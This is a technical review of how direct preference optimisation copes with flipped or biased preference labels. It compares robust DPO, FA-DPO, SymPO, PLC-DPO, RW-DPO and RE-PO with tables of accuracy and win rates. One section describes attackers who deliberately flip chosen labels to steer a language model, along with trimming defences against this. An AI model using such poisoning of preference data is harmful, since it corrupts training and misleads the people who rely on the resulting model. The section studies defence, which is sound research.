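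| Labels | Accurate response chosen, if more detailed | Accurate response chosen, if less detailed | Weight on accuracy | Weight on detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 95% | 95% | 2.94 | 0 |
| 20% random flips | 77% | 77% | 1.21 | 0 |
| 20% flips, all where the accurate response is less detailed | 95% | 59% | 1.65 | 1.29 |

Random flips weaken the learned preference, so the model is less confident but still ranks every pair correctly. When the same number of flips is tied to detail, the model gives detail almost as much weight as accuracy, which rotates the vector of the two weights by 38 degrees. The model then prefers a less accurate response whenever the extra detail is enough to make up for it, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

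Robust DPO would make the turn worse in this example. It assumes that the 20% of flips are spread evenly across all pairs, so it also corrects the pairs that have none. On those pairs, the margin *a* + *b* grows without limit, while *a* − *b* settles at 0.62. The two weights end up nearly equal, and the turn approaches 45 degrees.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* gives the argument for any number of features. When flips are random, a label depends on the features only through the true margin. If the features are also spread evenly in all directions, the fitted preference points the right way and only its length shrinks. When flips depend on the features, even a small minority of them can change its direction. For example, with evenly spread features, labellers whose preference is 18 degrees from the true one contradict it on only 10% of pairs, because 18 is a tenth of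 180. Their labels fit the wrong preference perfectly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

The paper also measures both effects in simulations with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, 10 or 50 features and flip rates from 10% to 40%, repeated 100 times per setting. Flips are random in one set of simulations, and in the other their probability rises steeply with a feature unrelated to the true preference. The angle error is the angle between the learned and the true preference, converted here from radians to degrees. The relative error is the distance between the learned and true weights divided by the length of the true weights, so it also reflects any shrinking of the learned weights.

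| Training | Random flips: angle error | Random flips: relative error | Feature-tied flips: angle error | Feature-tied flips: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 8.6° | 0.16 | 8.8° | 0.17 |
| DPO | 21.9° | 0.63 | 33.9° | 0.67 |
| Robust DPO | 21.9° | 0.41 | 33.9° | 0.56 |
| RW-DPO | 21.7° | 0.38 | 32.4° | 0.53 |

Robust DPO restored much of the lost length but did not improve the direction. RW-DPO, the paper's own method, lowers the weight of labels that the model strongly contradicts. It had the smallest angle error of any method under feature-tied flips, but only 1.5 degrees less than plain DPO. At 40% feature-tied flips, DPO's error was 58 degrees and no method did noticeably better.

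Random flips also increased the angle error, from 8.6 to 21.9 degrees, even though they don't turn the preference in a consistent direction. The likely reason is that random flips multiply the estimation error by 1/(1 − 2ε). This factor averages 2.6 over the four flip rates, which would give an angle error of 22.4 degrees. More data would remove this part of the error.

The two sets of simulations also differ in their features, which follow a symmetric bell curve under random flips but a skewed distribution under feature-tied ones. In a simulation that combined feature-tied flips with bell-curve features, DPO kept its direction about as well as under random flips. Skewed features are also a poor model of preference pairs. Swapping two responses reverses every difference between them, so if their order is random, the differences must be symmetric overall. The simulations show that DPO's direction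 can turn, but the 12-degree gap is weak evidence of how much it turns in real data.

### FA-DPO: a flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues tried to learn which pairs have unreliable labels. Their method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), assumes that a labeller first forms a true preference and that something then flips the label with a probability ε that depends on the pair. If *p* is the model's probability for the recorded label before any flip, the loss is

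$$L_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big], \qquad \varepsilon = \sigma(\omega \cdot h + \omega_0)$$

This is the exact likelihood of a noisy label, which Chowdhury and colleagues considered with one flip rate for the whole dataset. Here a logistic regression with weights ω predicts the rate for each pair from six features *h*. These are the average and the gap, across the two responses, of length, the model's log-probability and DPO's implicit reward. The reasoning is that people make more mistakes on long or hard-to-read texts, and that the rewards show how clearly the model separates the two responses.

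All the gaps are absolute values, so they stay the same if the two responses are swapped. FA-DPO can therefore represent carelessness better than bias. For example, it can learn that labels are unreliable when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that labellers favour the longer one. In the accuracy-and-detail example, these features couldn't show whether the more detailed response was also the more accurate one.

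The estimated flip probability changes how strongly each pair pulls on the model. If the model separates the two responses by a margin of 2, the weights are:

| Estimated flip probability | Weight if the model agrees with the label | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.23 | −0.09 |

A negative weight trains the model towards the opposite of the label, so FA-DPO can reverse labels that it believes to be flipped.

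Training alternates between the language model and the flip model, with 20 or 50 batches for each. The order matters because the likelihood has two equally good solutions. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and *p* with 1 − *p* leaves it unchanged, so a model that follows the labels fits no better than one that reverses them all. Xu and colleagues therefore add a warm-up stage that trains the flip model using what the language model learns early on, before it starts to fit wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped on one dataset, accuracy was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it.

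One of their theorems shows that the language model reaches the right solution if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other shows that the flip model reaches the right solution if the language model is already correct. Neither covers the start of training, when both are wrong, so the theorems don't establish whether the alternation works.

### A favourable test

Xu and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a much wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. They created the flips with a logistic model that used the same kinds of feature as FA-DPO, so the simulated noise has the form that FA-DPO assumes. They flipped every pair whose flip probability exceeded 80%, and tuned the model so that this flipped 10 to 40% of pairs. To make the test harder, they let FA-DPO see only the length features when flips were present.

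The accuracies on unflipped test labels were:

| Dataset and method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| UltraFeedback, robust DPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| HH_Golden, robust DPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
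| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

FA-DPO's result of 98.8% on HH_Golden with 40% of labels flipped suggests that length alone could identify nearly all the flipped labels. Real errors are unlikely to be so easy to predict.

DPO's accuracy declines because the threshold reverses the label of every pair in the affected group, so a model can learn the reversal as a rule, which it cannot do when flips are random. If DPO learns the right preference on the other pairs and exactly the opposite on the affected ones, its original accuracy *q* falls to *q* − η(2*q* − 1) at flip rate η. This formula predicts accuracies of 89, 79, 70 and 60% for HH_Golden at the four flip rates, and 65, 61, 57 and 54% for UltraFeedback. The measured accuracies are all within 5 points of these predictions.

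The win rates against the SFT model, judged by DeepSeek-V3 on 1,000 prompts, tell a less consistent story:

| Dataset and method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 67.0 | 60.1 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, conservative DPO | 66.7 | 67.8 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| UltraFeedback, ROPO | 66.8 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 67.3 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 66.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
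| HH_Golden, DPO | 87.0 | 34.1 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 26.9 |
| HH_Golden, conservative DPO | 88.4 | 57.0 | 62.3 | 37.8 | 49.1 |
| HH_Golden, ROPO | 70.5 | 81.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 88.7 | 88.9 | 82.9 | 87.7 | 78.6 |

On UltraFeedback, conservative DPO's accuracy fell from 67 to 54% while its win rate stayed the same. DPO's win rate recovered as flips increased from 20 to 40%, even though its accuracy approached chance. FA-DPO never led the best baseline by more than 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points for such a difference. The change from no flips to the lowest flip rate is also unreliable, because the runs without flips used all 61,100 pairs, while the runs with injected flips used only the 42,400 pairs with clear score gaps.

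HH_Golden shows the opposite mismatch. With 10% of the labels flipped, DPO still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its responses lost to the SFT model's about two-thirds of the time. Xu and colleagues attribute this fragility to the chosen and rejected responses coming from distinct distributions.

FA-DPO kept its advantage on larger backbones. With 40% flips on UltraFeedback and GPT-4o as the judge, it won 68.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, against 56.1% for DPO, and 59.0% with Mistral-7B, against 35.4% for DPO. With 20% flips, its lead over DPO on Llama was only 2.2 points. These results are a good reason to model flips that depend on the pair when the features can predict them. They don't isolate the effect of the noise type, because the main experiments include no matching runs with random flips.

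### SymPO and errors that depend on response order

Some labellers click on the first response out of habit. They make no mistakes when the first response is better and many when the second is. Nishimori and colleagues argue that such noise is equivalent to random flips. A reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the two responses and the label leaves the loss unchanged. One can therefore imagine shuffling the order of every pair. If the first response is better in a share π of pairs, and the error rates are ε₁ when the first is better and ε₂ when the second is, both rates become

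$$\varepsilon = \pi\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon_2$$

With π = 80%, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 50%, the result is 10%.

This works if a response's position is unrelated to its content. The proof shows that the error rates for the two positions become equal on average, but not that every kind of pair has the same rate. Nishimori and colleagues' own example, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, is a harder case. After shuffling, the labels still favour whatever is typical of GPT-4's writing, and a reward model can learn this bias. The paper acknowledges that its theory leaves out errors that depend on the pair, such as more frequent mistakes on similar responses.

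Their method, SymPO, replaces DPO's logistic loss with a symmetric one, whose values for a label and for its opposite always add up to the same constant *K*. One version uses the sigmoid loss σ(−*m*), the same as ROPO's bounded term, and another uses the ramp loss. If the flip rate varies from pair to pair, the average symmetric loss on a pair is

$$\varepsilon K + (1-2\varepsilon)\,L(m)$$

A pair with a 40% flip rate has a fifth of the influence of a pair with none. A model flexible enough to fit every pair would still rank them all correctly, but a simpler one would mostly fit the pairs with reliable labels. Above a 50% flip rate, a pair trains the model toward the wrong ranking, and no symmetric loss can prevent that.

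The language-model experiments used only random flips, so they don't test the claim about response order. The mean win rates over ten seeds for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 0, 20, 30 and 40% flips, were:

| Loss | HH-RLHF | Points lost, 0 to 40% | UltraFeedback | Points lost, 0 to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 / 81.8 / 81.5 / 79.6 | 4.9 | 60.3 / 58.3 / 57.0 / 55.5 | 4.8 |
| Conservative DPO | 84.3 / 80.8 / 80.6 / 79.7 | 4.6 | 60.2 / 56.8 / 55.4 / 54.4 | 5.8 |
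| Robust DPO | 84.4 / 81.6 / 81.0 / 79.7 | 4.7 | 60.4 / 58.1 / 56.6 / 55.2 | 5.2 |
| ROPO's loss only | 86.3 / 83.6 / 82.8 / 81.2 | 5.1 | 62.9 / 62.9 / 61.0 / 58.4 | 4.5 |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5 / 85.1 / 82.4 / 79.7 | 5.8 | 61.2 / 62.1 / 60.6 / 59.5 | 1.7 |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8 / 84.4 / 83.9 / 82.1 | 3.7 | 63.3 / 63.5 / 62.8 / 60.7 | 2.6 |

DPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO are the same loss when the flip rate is zero, so their averages at that rate differ only by chance. The difference is 0.2 points on each dataset. At 40% flips, the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 2.5 points on HH-RLHF and 5.2 on UltraFeedback, which by that standard is a real lead.

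However, these averages leave out the variation between training runs. If its standard deviation is 1.8 points, as in one of the DPO tests in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the difference between two single runs has a margin of error of about 5 points. Only the UltraFeedback gap is that large, and more than half of it existed without flips. From 0 to 40% flips, scores fell by 3.7 points on HH-RLHF and 2.6 on UltraFeedback with the sigmoid loss, compared with 4.9 and 4.8 with DPO, so the sigmoid loss was only slightly less sensitive to flips.

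The comparison with robust DPO is doubtful for another reason. The formula printed for it has a wrong sign, which turns it into a scaled-up form of conservative DPO. If the code has the same error, the experiment didn't test robust DPO.

The journal version, *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), drops "robust" from the title and claims "competitive or higher performance" compared with existing robust methods at high noise. The claim fits this table, where ROPO's loss comes close to SymPO on HH-RLHF and falls behind mainly on UltraFeedback when 30 and 40% of labels are flipped.

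### Flips placed on purpose

An attacker who can change a few labels would choose them deliberately. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies how to limit the damage when an attacker picks the flips to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour. Its theory covers log-linear models, in which flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount throughout training. The size of the change depends on how much the two responses differ in the model's features, not on which one the label favours. A defender can therefore calculate it in advance without knowing which labels are wrong.

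Two proposed defences, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, both need an upper limit *K* on the number of flips. Trim-K removes the *K* pairs on which a flip would have the largest effect. Soft-Trim-K keeps all pairs but gives the most influential ones less weight. In an invented example, flipping any one of 100 pairs has an effect of 2, and flipping any one of the other 9,900 has an effect of 0.5. An attacker with 100 flips could cause a total effect of up to 200 on the full dataset, but at most 50 after Trim-K with *K* = 100.

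Trimming also removes correct labels from the pairs that would have taught the model most. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far training can drift from clean-label DPO, whichever labels the attacker flips, and separate the drift caused by the defence from the drift caused by the surviving flips. They stress that this limit doesn't predict which defence will do best against a particular attack.

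In experiments on Stanford Human Preferences (a set of Reddit answers), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, hard trimming helped most when the flips were concentrated on high-impact pairs. It has no advantage under random flips because the pairs it removes contain no more errors than the rest. Gao and colleagues' filter failed on random flips for the same reason. Soft trimming was a compromise that kept more of the clean information. Stronger regularization limited how far an attack could move the model, but also moved the model away from what clean-label DPO would have learned.

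Corrections for random flips don't protect against flips that all push in one direction. Robust DPO, for example, subtracts only the effect that a representative sample of flips would have had. Estimating the flip rate doesn't help, because the rate doesn't measure the direction of the flips.

### Labels that only look wrong

The turned preference in the accuracy-and-detail example can also arise from disagreement between labellers, without feature-tied flips. Suppose that 60% of labellers judge by accuracy and 40% by detail, and that each group applies its own standard correctly 95% of the time. If the more accurate response is also more detailed, both groups choose it 95% of the time. If it is less detailed, labellers choose it 59% of the time overall (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%). The feature-tied flips produce the same figures, so no method that uses only the responses and one label per pair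 could tell the two situations apart.

Someone who cares only about accuracy would find a fifth of the labels flipped. Someone who cares about detail would find even more flipped, because the group that cares about accuracy is larger. Such a split is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues found that differing tastes in detail were the most common cause of disagreement in their two datasets. Image preferences raise the same problem when one picture follows the prompt more closely and another looks better. Collecting a separate label for each quality, or recording who gave each label, would show whether the labellers were divided or careless.

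### Why the noise type made no difference in 2024

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three noise sources at equal error rates. In all three, only the gap in quality could affect the chance of an error, and at settings below 50% the better response in every pair was still the more likely choice. Such noise mainly weakens a preference. The study didn't include errors that favour a feature other than quality, or groups of pairs with mostly reversed labels, so its result doesn't conflict with the larger losses that Xu and colleagues found.

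Even among errors that only shrink the preference, the type of error may have some effect. A flip on a close pair does little harm, since the two responses are almost equally good, but is also nearly impossible to detect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that if flipped and correct labels are equally common, even someone who knows the true margin *d* misclassifies a label with probability at least 1/(1 + *e*^|*d*|). This is 38% at a margin of 0.5 and 2% at a margin of 4. In simulations with flips only on pairs with margins of 3.5 or more, the paper's method, RW-DPO, flagged 95% of the flips and less than 1% of the correct labels. Gao and colleagues tested plain DPO, which doesn't try to detect flips, so they couldn't have seen this difference.

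No study here ran random and feature-tied flips at equal rates on the same language model, but two experiments on UltraFeedback allow a rough comparison. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, 30% random flips lowered DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs by 1.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with Pythia-1B, 30% pair-dependent flips lowered it by 12.8 points. The experiments also used different base models, data filters and training recipes, but these seem unlikely to explain a ninefold gap.

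A random-flip curve is therefore a reasonable guide to the harm from careless slips and misjudged close calls, but it is probably too optimistic about errors that share a direction. An audit of the labels can show which kind of error is more likely. If the better response is longer in 60% of pairs, random errors would favour the longer response 40% of the time. If the labels that the audit finds wrong favour it 70% of the time, the errors are pushing the model towards longer responses, and the random-flip curve will understate their harm.

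## Training on flipped labels and beating clean-label training: two tests of 2026

FA-DPO predicts which labels are unreliable from features such as length. Two newer methods, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, use only the margin that the model gives each pair during training, and weaken or reverse labels that conflict with it. With up to 30% of the labels flipped, both produced models that beat DPO trained on clean labels. But the record of what they corrected doesn't support the conclusion that they find the flipped labels.

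### One update of each method

PLC-DPO, short for posterior label correction, treats each label as possibly correct, flipped or tied. "Tied" means that the pair gives no clear reason to prefer either response. As *PLC-DPO* describes, the method first standardises the pair's margin *m*, using the running mean μ and standard deviation *s* of recent margins. It then computes three weights that add up to 1:

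$$z = \frac{m-\mu}{s}, \qquad q_{\text{correct}} \propto e^{z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{flipped}} \propto e^{-z/0.55}, \qquad q_{\text{tied}} \propto e^{-|z|/1.15}$$

The constants are those of the default preset, and the formulas assume that the three states start out equally likely. With *L(m)* as the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{PLC}} = (1-h)\,L(m) + h\Big[q_{\text{correct}}\,L(m) + q_{\text{flipped}}\,L(-m) + q_{\text{tied}}\log\!\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)\Big]$$

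The last term pulls the margin towards zero. The correction strength *h* ranges from 0 to 0.85 and is larger when one of the three weights dominates. It is zero for the first 7% of training because the margins don't mean much yet.

Suppose recent margins average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a pair has a margin of −0.25. Then *z* is −1, the weight for "flipped" is 0.91 and *h* is 0.76. About 70% of the loss favours the reversed label and 26% the recorded one, so the update moves the model away from the recorded label.

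RW-DPO, or reliability-weighted DPO, gives each pair a weight *w* from 0 to 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

$$P(\text{label}) = w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

A pair with *w* = 1 trains as in DPO, a pair with *w* = 0.5 has no effect, and a pair with *w* = 0 trains as if its label were reversed. The likelihood is the same as FA-DPO's with *w* = 1 − ε, except that RW-DPO estimates each weight directly. Unconstrained weights for every pair could discount or reverse any label, so a penalty discourages weights below 1.

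To update the weight, RW-DPO divides the margin by a robust measure of spread *s* but doesn't subtract the mean. If *m*/*s* is −0.85 or higher, *w* stays at exactly 1. Otherwise its first value is

$$w = \frac{\lambda\,(1+|a|)}{2|a|\,(1+\lambda)}, \qquad a = \tanh\frac{m}{2s}, \qquad \lambda = e^{0.85}-1 \approx 1.34$$

The penalty shrinks as *w* falls, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until *w* stabilizes. For a margin of −1 and a spread of 0.5, the first value is 0.66 and the final one is 0.64. The algorithm then trains the language model for one step with the weights held fixed. At the settings used for language models, no weight can fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO reduces the influence of suspicious labels but never reverses them.

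The next table shows the resulting gradient weights, with the same mean and spread as before. A negative weight trains the model towards the opposite of the label.

| Margin as labelled | DPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| −0.25 | 0.56 | −0.13 | 0.56 |
| −1.00 | 0.73 | −0.12 | 0.12 |

PLC-DPO subtracts the mean margin, so it treats any below-average margin as evidence of a flip. At a margin of 0.10, the model's ranking matches the label, but PLC-DPO still cuts the pair's weight by more than half. RW-DPO changes only the last pair. Its reliability weight of 0.64 reduces that pair's gradient weight from 0.73 to 0.12, a larger cut than 0.64 might suggest.

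### Clean-label DPO as the opponent

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* compared the two methods using PLC-DPO's training recipe and evaluation code. The base model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on chat data and then trained with low-rank adaptation on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs for two epochs. The researchers flipped 0 to 30% of the labels at random and ran every setting with three seeds. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of clean-label DPO, also trained for two epochs. The researchers averaged the results over three clean-label models.

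| Training | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Robust DPO and conservative DPO were given the true rate of injected label flips. Even so, robust DPO recovered only part of the performance that DPO lost, while PLC-DPO and RW-DPO showed no drop in performance.

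RW-DPO's win rate rose from 52.8 to 55.1%, but its three runs at 30% flips had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so the rise isn't evidence that flips help. The differences between PLC-DPO and RW-DPO are also within the variation between runs. Both methods' lead over clean-label DPO is better supported, since it appears at all four flip rates and exceeds the sampling error of about 2 points. But every comparison used the same prompts and the same three reference models, so the eight results aren't independent.

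The researchers chose RW-DPO's cutoff of 0.85 using one of the runs they report. This probably made little difference, because cutoffs of 0.85, 1 and 1.25 gave win rates within 0.1 points of one another on that run.

The original PLC-DPO experiments on this backbone also measured win rates against DPO trained on clean labels, using one epoch of training and the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. PLC-DPO's win rates were 66.9, 65.6, 71.3 and 61.9% with 5, 10, 20 and 30% of labels flipped. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about 10 points. ROPO was the closest baseline at 55 to 65%, and the other methods fell to between 27 and 39% at 30% flips. One of those baselines is labeled "rDPO", but its citation in the paper is to a method that controls response length, so it may not be robust DPO.

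Win rates can rise with the flip rate when methods are compared with a different reference. In another test, *PLC-DPO* compared methods with DPO trained on the same flipped labels, using Qwen2.5-7B and the Nectar preference dataset. PLC-DPO's win rate rose from 50.0% without flips to 72.3% with 30% of labels flipped, and ROPO's rose from 25.9% to 69.3%. The methods themselves may not have improved, because the flips had weakened the DPO model they were compared with. This design shows which method to choose for a given noisy dataset, but not how much the flips reduced quality.

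**The curves were flat only after a second epoch.** After one epoch, measured against the same two-epoch reference, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% without flips to 32.6% with 30% flips. RW-DPO's fell from 48.8% to 31.6%, though with a different cutoff. DPO's fell less, from 37.8% to 26.4%, so someone who stopped after one epoch would have concluded that both new methods were at least as sensitive to flips as DPO. At 30% flips, the second epoch raised PLC-DPO's win rate by 21 points and DPO's by only 8.

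### Where the corrections fell

The researchers knew which labels they had flipped, so they could check whether the methods corrected the right ones. They defined the correction as 1 − *w* for RW-DPO, and as the share of the loss that favours the reversed label for PLC-DPO. If a method corrected pairs regardless of whether their labels were flipped, flipped pairs would receive a share of its total correction equal to the flip rate.

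| Measure | 10% flips | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO, average correction per pair | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| PLC-DPO, share of correction on flipped pairs | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| RW-DPO, average correction per pair | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| RW-DPO, share of correction on flipped pairs | 26% | 43% | 51% |

PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. RW-DPO's corrections fell on them 1.7 to 2.6 times as often as chance, but it reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11 to 13% of the others. The two methods had almost the same win rates even though RW-DPO was better at targeting flipped pairs. A win rate that stays flat as more labels are flipped therefore doesn't show that a method found the flipped pairs.

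The figures for PLC-DPO are less certain because its code doesn't store the corrections made during training. The researchers reconstructed them from the final model, whereas RW-DPO's come from the second epoch of training. PLC-DPO's exact match with chance is also surprising, because its final models ordered 61 to 64% of held-out pairs correctly, so their margins should have conflicted with flipped labels more often than with correct ones. Two epochs of training may have led the models to fit both kinds of label equally well.

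Measurements in *PLC-DPO* differ from these and from one another. In one test with 20% flips, the average "flipped" weight during training was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest. In a random draw of one flipped and one unflipped pair, the flipped pair had the higher weight 73% of the time (chance is 50%). But in a test that flipped only "hard" pairs, this figure was 29% at a 5% flip rate and 59% at 30%. At the lower rate, PLC-DPO corrected flipped pairs less than the others. It also rated "flipped" as the most likely state for 26% of all pairs, although only 5% had been flipped. How well PLC-DPO finds flips seems to depend on which pairs are flipped and when the measurement is made.

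### Why flipped labels could beat clean ones

Both methods beat clean-label DPO even with no injected flips, so at least part of their lead doesn't come from resisting such flips.

**Errors in the original labels.** "Clean" labels may contain many errors, and a method that corrects them could beat DPO. On 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model used as judge disagreed with 22.9% of the labels. PLC-DPO's "flipped" weight predicted these disagreements fairly well. It was higher for a disputed pair than for an undisputed one 78% of the time.

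Cleaner labels can't fully explain the result at 30% flips. Suppose the judge is always right, every pair that RW-DPO down-weighted had a wrong label, and RW-DPO had dropped all those pairs. Even in this best case, 26% of the remaining labels would be wrong, more than the 23% in clean-label DPO's data. At 10% flips, the same calculation leaves 18% wrong, so cleaner labels could explain that result.

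Results on other datasets also fit this explanation poorly, since PLC-DPO's lead doesn't simply grow with the number of wrong labels. HH-Golden replaces the chosen responses of HH-RLHF with better ones, so few of its labels should be wrong. Yet with Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO beat DPO in 72.7% of comparisons on it, more than the 63.3% on UltraFeedback. On Nectar and another dataset that the paper regards as fairly clean, PLC-DPO had almost no advantage, winning 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons.

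**A general effect on training.** Both methods reduce the influence of labels that conflict with the model's current margins, whether those labels are right or wrong. This could act as a regularizer, because difficult pairs no longer produce the largest gradients. The effect is more selective than that of conservative DPO, which restrains the model by weakening every label and had the lowest win rates in the test.

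The methods may instead let the model move further in the direction it has already taken. Without flips, the second epoch raised DPO's win rate by 12 points. After one epoch on these unflipped labels, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO nearly matched two-epoch DPO, so part of their lead may come from faster training. Training DPO on clean labels for three or four epochs would test this. If that model also beat the two-epoch reference by about 4 points, the methods would have no special advantage on clean labels.

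An ablation (removing one component at a time) in *PLC-DPO* shows that reversing labels is an important part of the method. Without injected flips, the full method's win rate averaged 59.0% over four sets of prompts. Removing the "flipped" state lowered it to 51.6%, and it was 53.4% when the method only gave uncertain pairs less weight. The ablation doesn't show whether reversal helps by correcting real errors or by reinforcing the model's existing tendencies.

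The accuracy results suggest that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO did not recover the true preferences. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy on clean held-out pairs fell from 64.0 to 61.0% for PLC-DPO and from 65.1 to 61.2% for RW-DPO, but only from 66.7 to 65.3% for DPO. At 30% flips, the two methods were about 4 points less accurate than DPO but had win rates about 20 points higher. If they had succeeded mainly by restoring the original labels, they should have agreed with more of the labels on the clean held-out pairs.

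The judge may favour a style that these methods happen to strengthen, such as longer answers. PLC-DPO can predict where the judge disagrees with the labels, which is consistent with this too, because a shared bias would produce that result as easily as both correctly identifying the better answer.

A limited check used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge for Qwen2.5-7B, without injected flips. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 56.8% on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 61.3% on the Vicuna prompts. With the reward model as judge, it was 61.4% on all 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 76.9% on Vicuna. PLC-DPO still came first among the five methods tested when Claude was the judge, but its lead was about half as large. The way the reward model scores responses could explain some of that difference, but so could chance, given so few prompts.

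The available results only partly separate these explanations. Finding injected flips can't be the main reason for the lead over clean-label DPO, and cleaner labels can't fully explain the lead at 30% flips. Separating the training effect from the judge's preferences would require repeating the flip test with an unrelated judge, a longer-trained reference and answers of similar length.

### How much one label can reveal

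Even an ideal method couldn't find all the flips, because people sometimes choose the worse response themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they do so with probability 1/(1 + *e*^|*d*|), where *d* is the true margin between the two responses. Flipping such a choice produces a label that favours the better response, so a flipped label is correct with that same probability.

If someone knows *d* exactly, and flipped and unflipped labels are equally common, they make the fewest errors by calling a label flipped whenever it favors the worse response. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this minimum error rate is 1/(1 + *e*^|*d*|), or 27% at *d* = 1 and 5% at *d* = 3.

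When flips are less common, a label that goes against the better response is less likely to be flipped. With 20% flips and a margin of 1, about 36% of labels go against the better response, but only 40% of those are flipped. The best guess is therefore that no label on such pairs is flipped, and this holds up to a margin of ln 4, or about 1.4. At a margin of 3, 83% of the labels that go against the better response are flipped, so correcting them makes sense.

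Identifying every flip in a dataset of *n* pairs requires every margin to be at least roughly ln *n*, which is 9.9 for the 19,852 pairs in the shared test. At this margin, labellers would choose the better response 99.995% of the time and would still be expected to make about one mistake in the whole dataset. But preference data contain many close pairs, and a real model has to estimate the margins from the same noisy labels. This helps explain why at most half of the pairs that RW-DPO down-weighted had flipped labels.

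The limit applies only to finding flips. A method such as robust DPO can still correct for them on average.

### What several annotators add

With several labels per pair, one can estimate which response people prefer without deciding whether any particular label was flipped. At a margin of 1, a single honest label goes against the better response 27% of the time, compared with 12% for the majority of five independent labels. The split also shows how clear the choice was, since a five-to-none vote suggests a wider margin than a three-to-two vote.

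A model's margins contain very little of this information. *PLC-DPO* applied a trained model to 10,461 pairs from MultiPref without showing it the annotators' votes. The average "tied" weight rose in the expected order, but only slightly, from 0.081 where annotators agreed unanimously to 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most called a tie.

If the data also record who gave each label, a method can learn which annotators to trust. *RE-PO*, presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, does this with expectation-maximization. It gives each annotator *k* a reliability η, the probability that their label matches the true preference. If *p* is the model's current probability for the preference that the label records, the confidence in that label is

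$$c = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

Suppose the model gives the recorded preference a probability of 30%. If the annotator's reliability is 95%, the confidence in the label is 89%, so the model should learn from it. If the annotator's reliability is 60%, the confidence is 39%, and most of the loss favours the opposite label. RE-PO trains the model on both labels, weighting the recorded one by the confidence and the opposite one by the remainder. It also moves each annotator's reliability towards the average confidence in their labels, then repeats the process.

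This works even if each pair has only one label, because an annotator's reliability is estimated from all the pairs they judged. Knowing that an annotator is careless raises the prior probability that their labels are flipped, but it doesn't help tell which response is better when the two are close.

*RE-PO* proves that its estimates of annotators' reliability converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match people's real preferences. No model meets this condition exactly, so the researchers also tested the estimates with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They simulated annotators by adding different amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback, and used GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates closely followed the actual reliabilities, including when one annotator stayed reliable and the other grew steadily worse.

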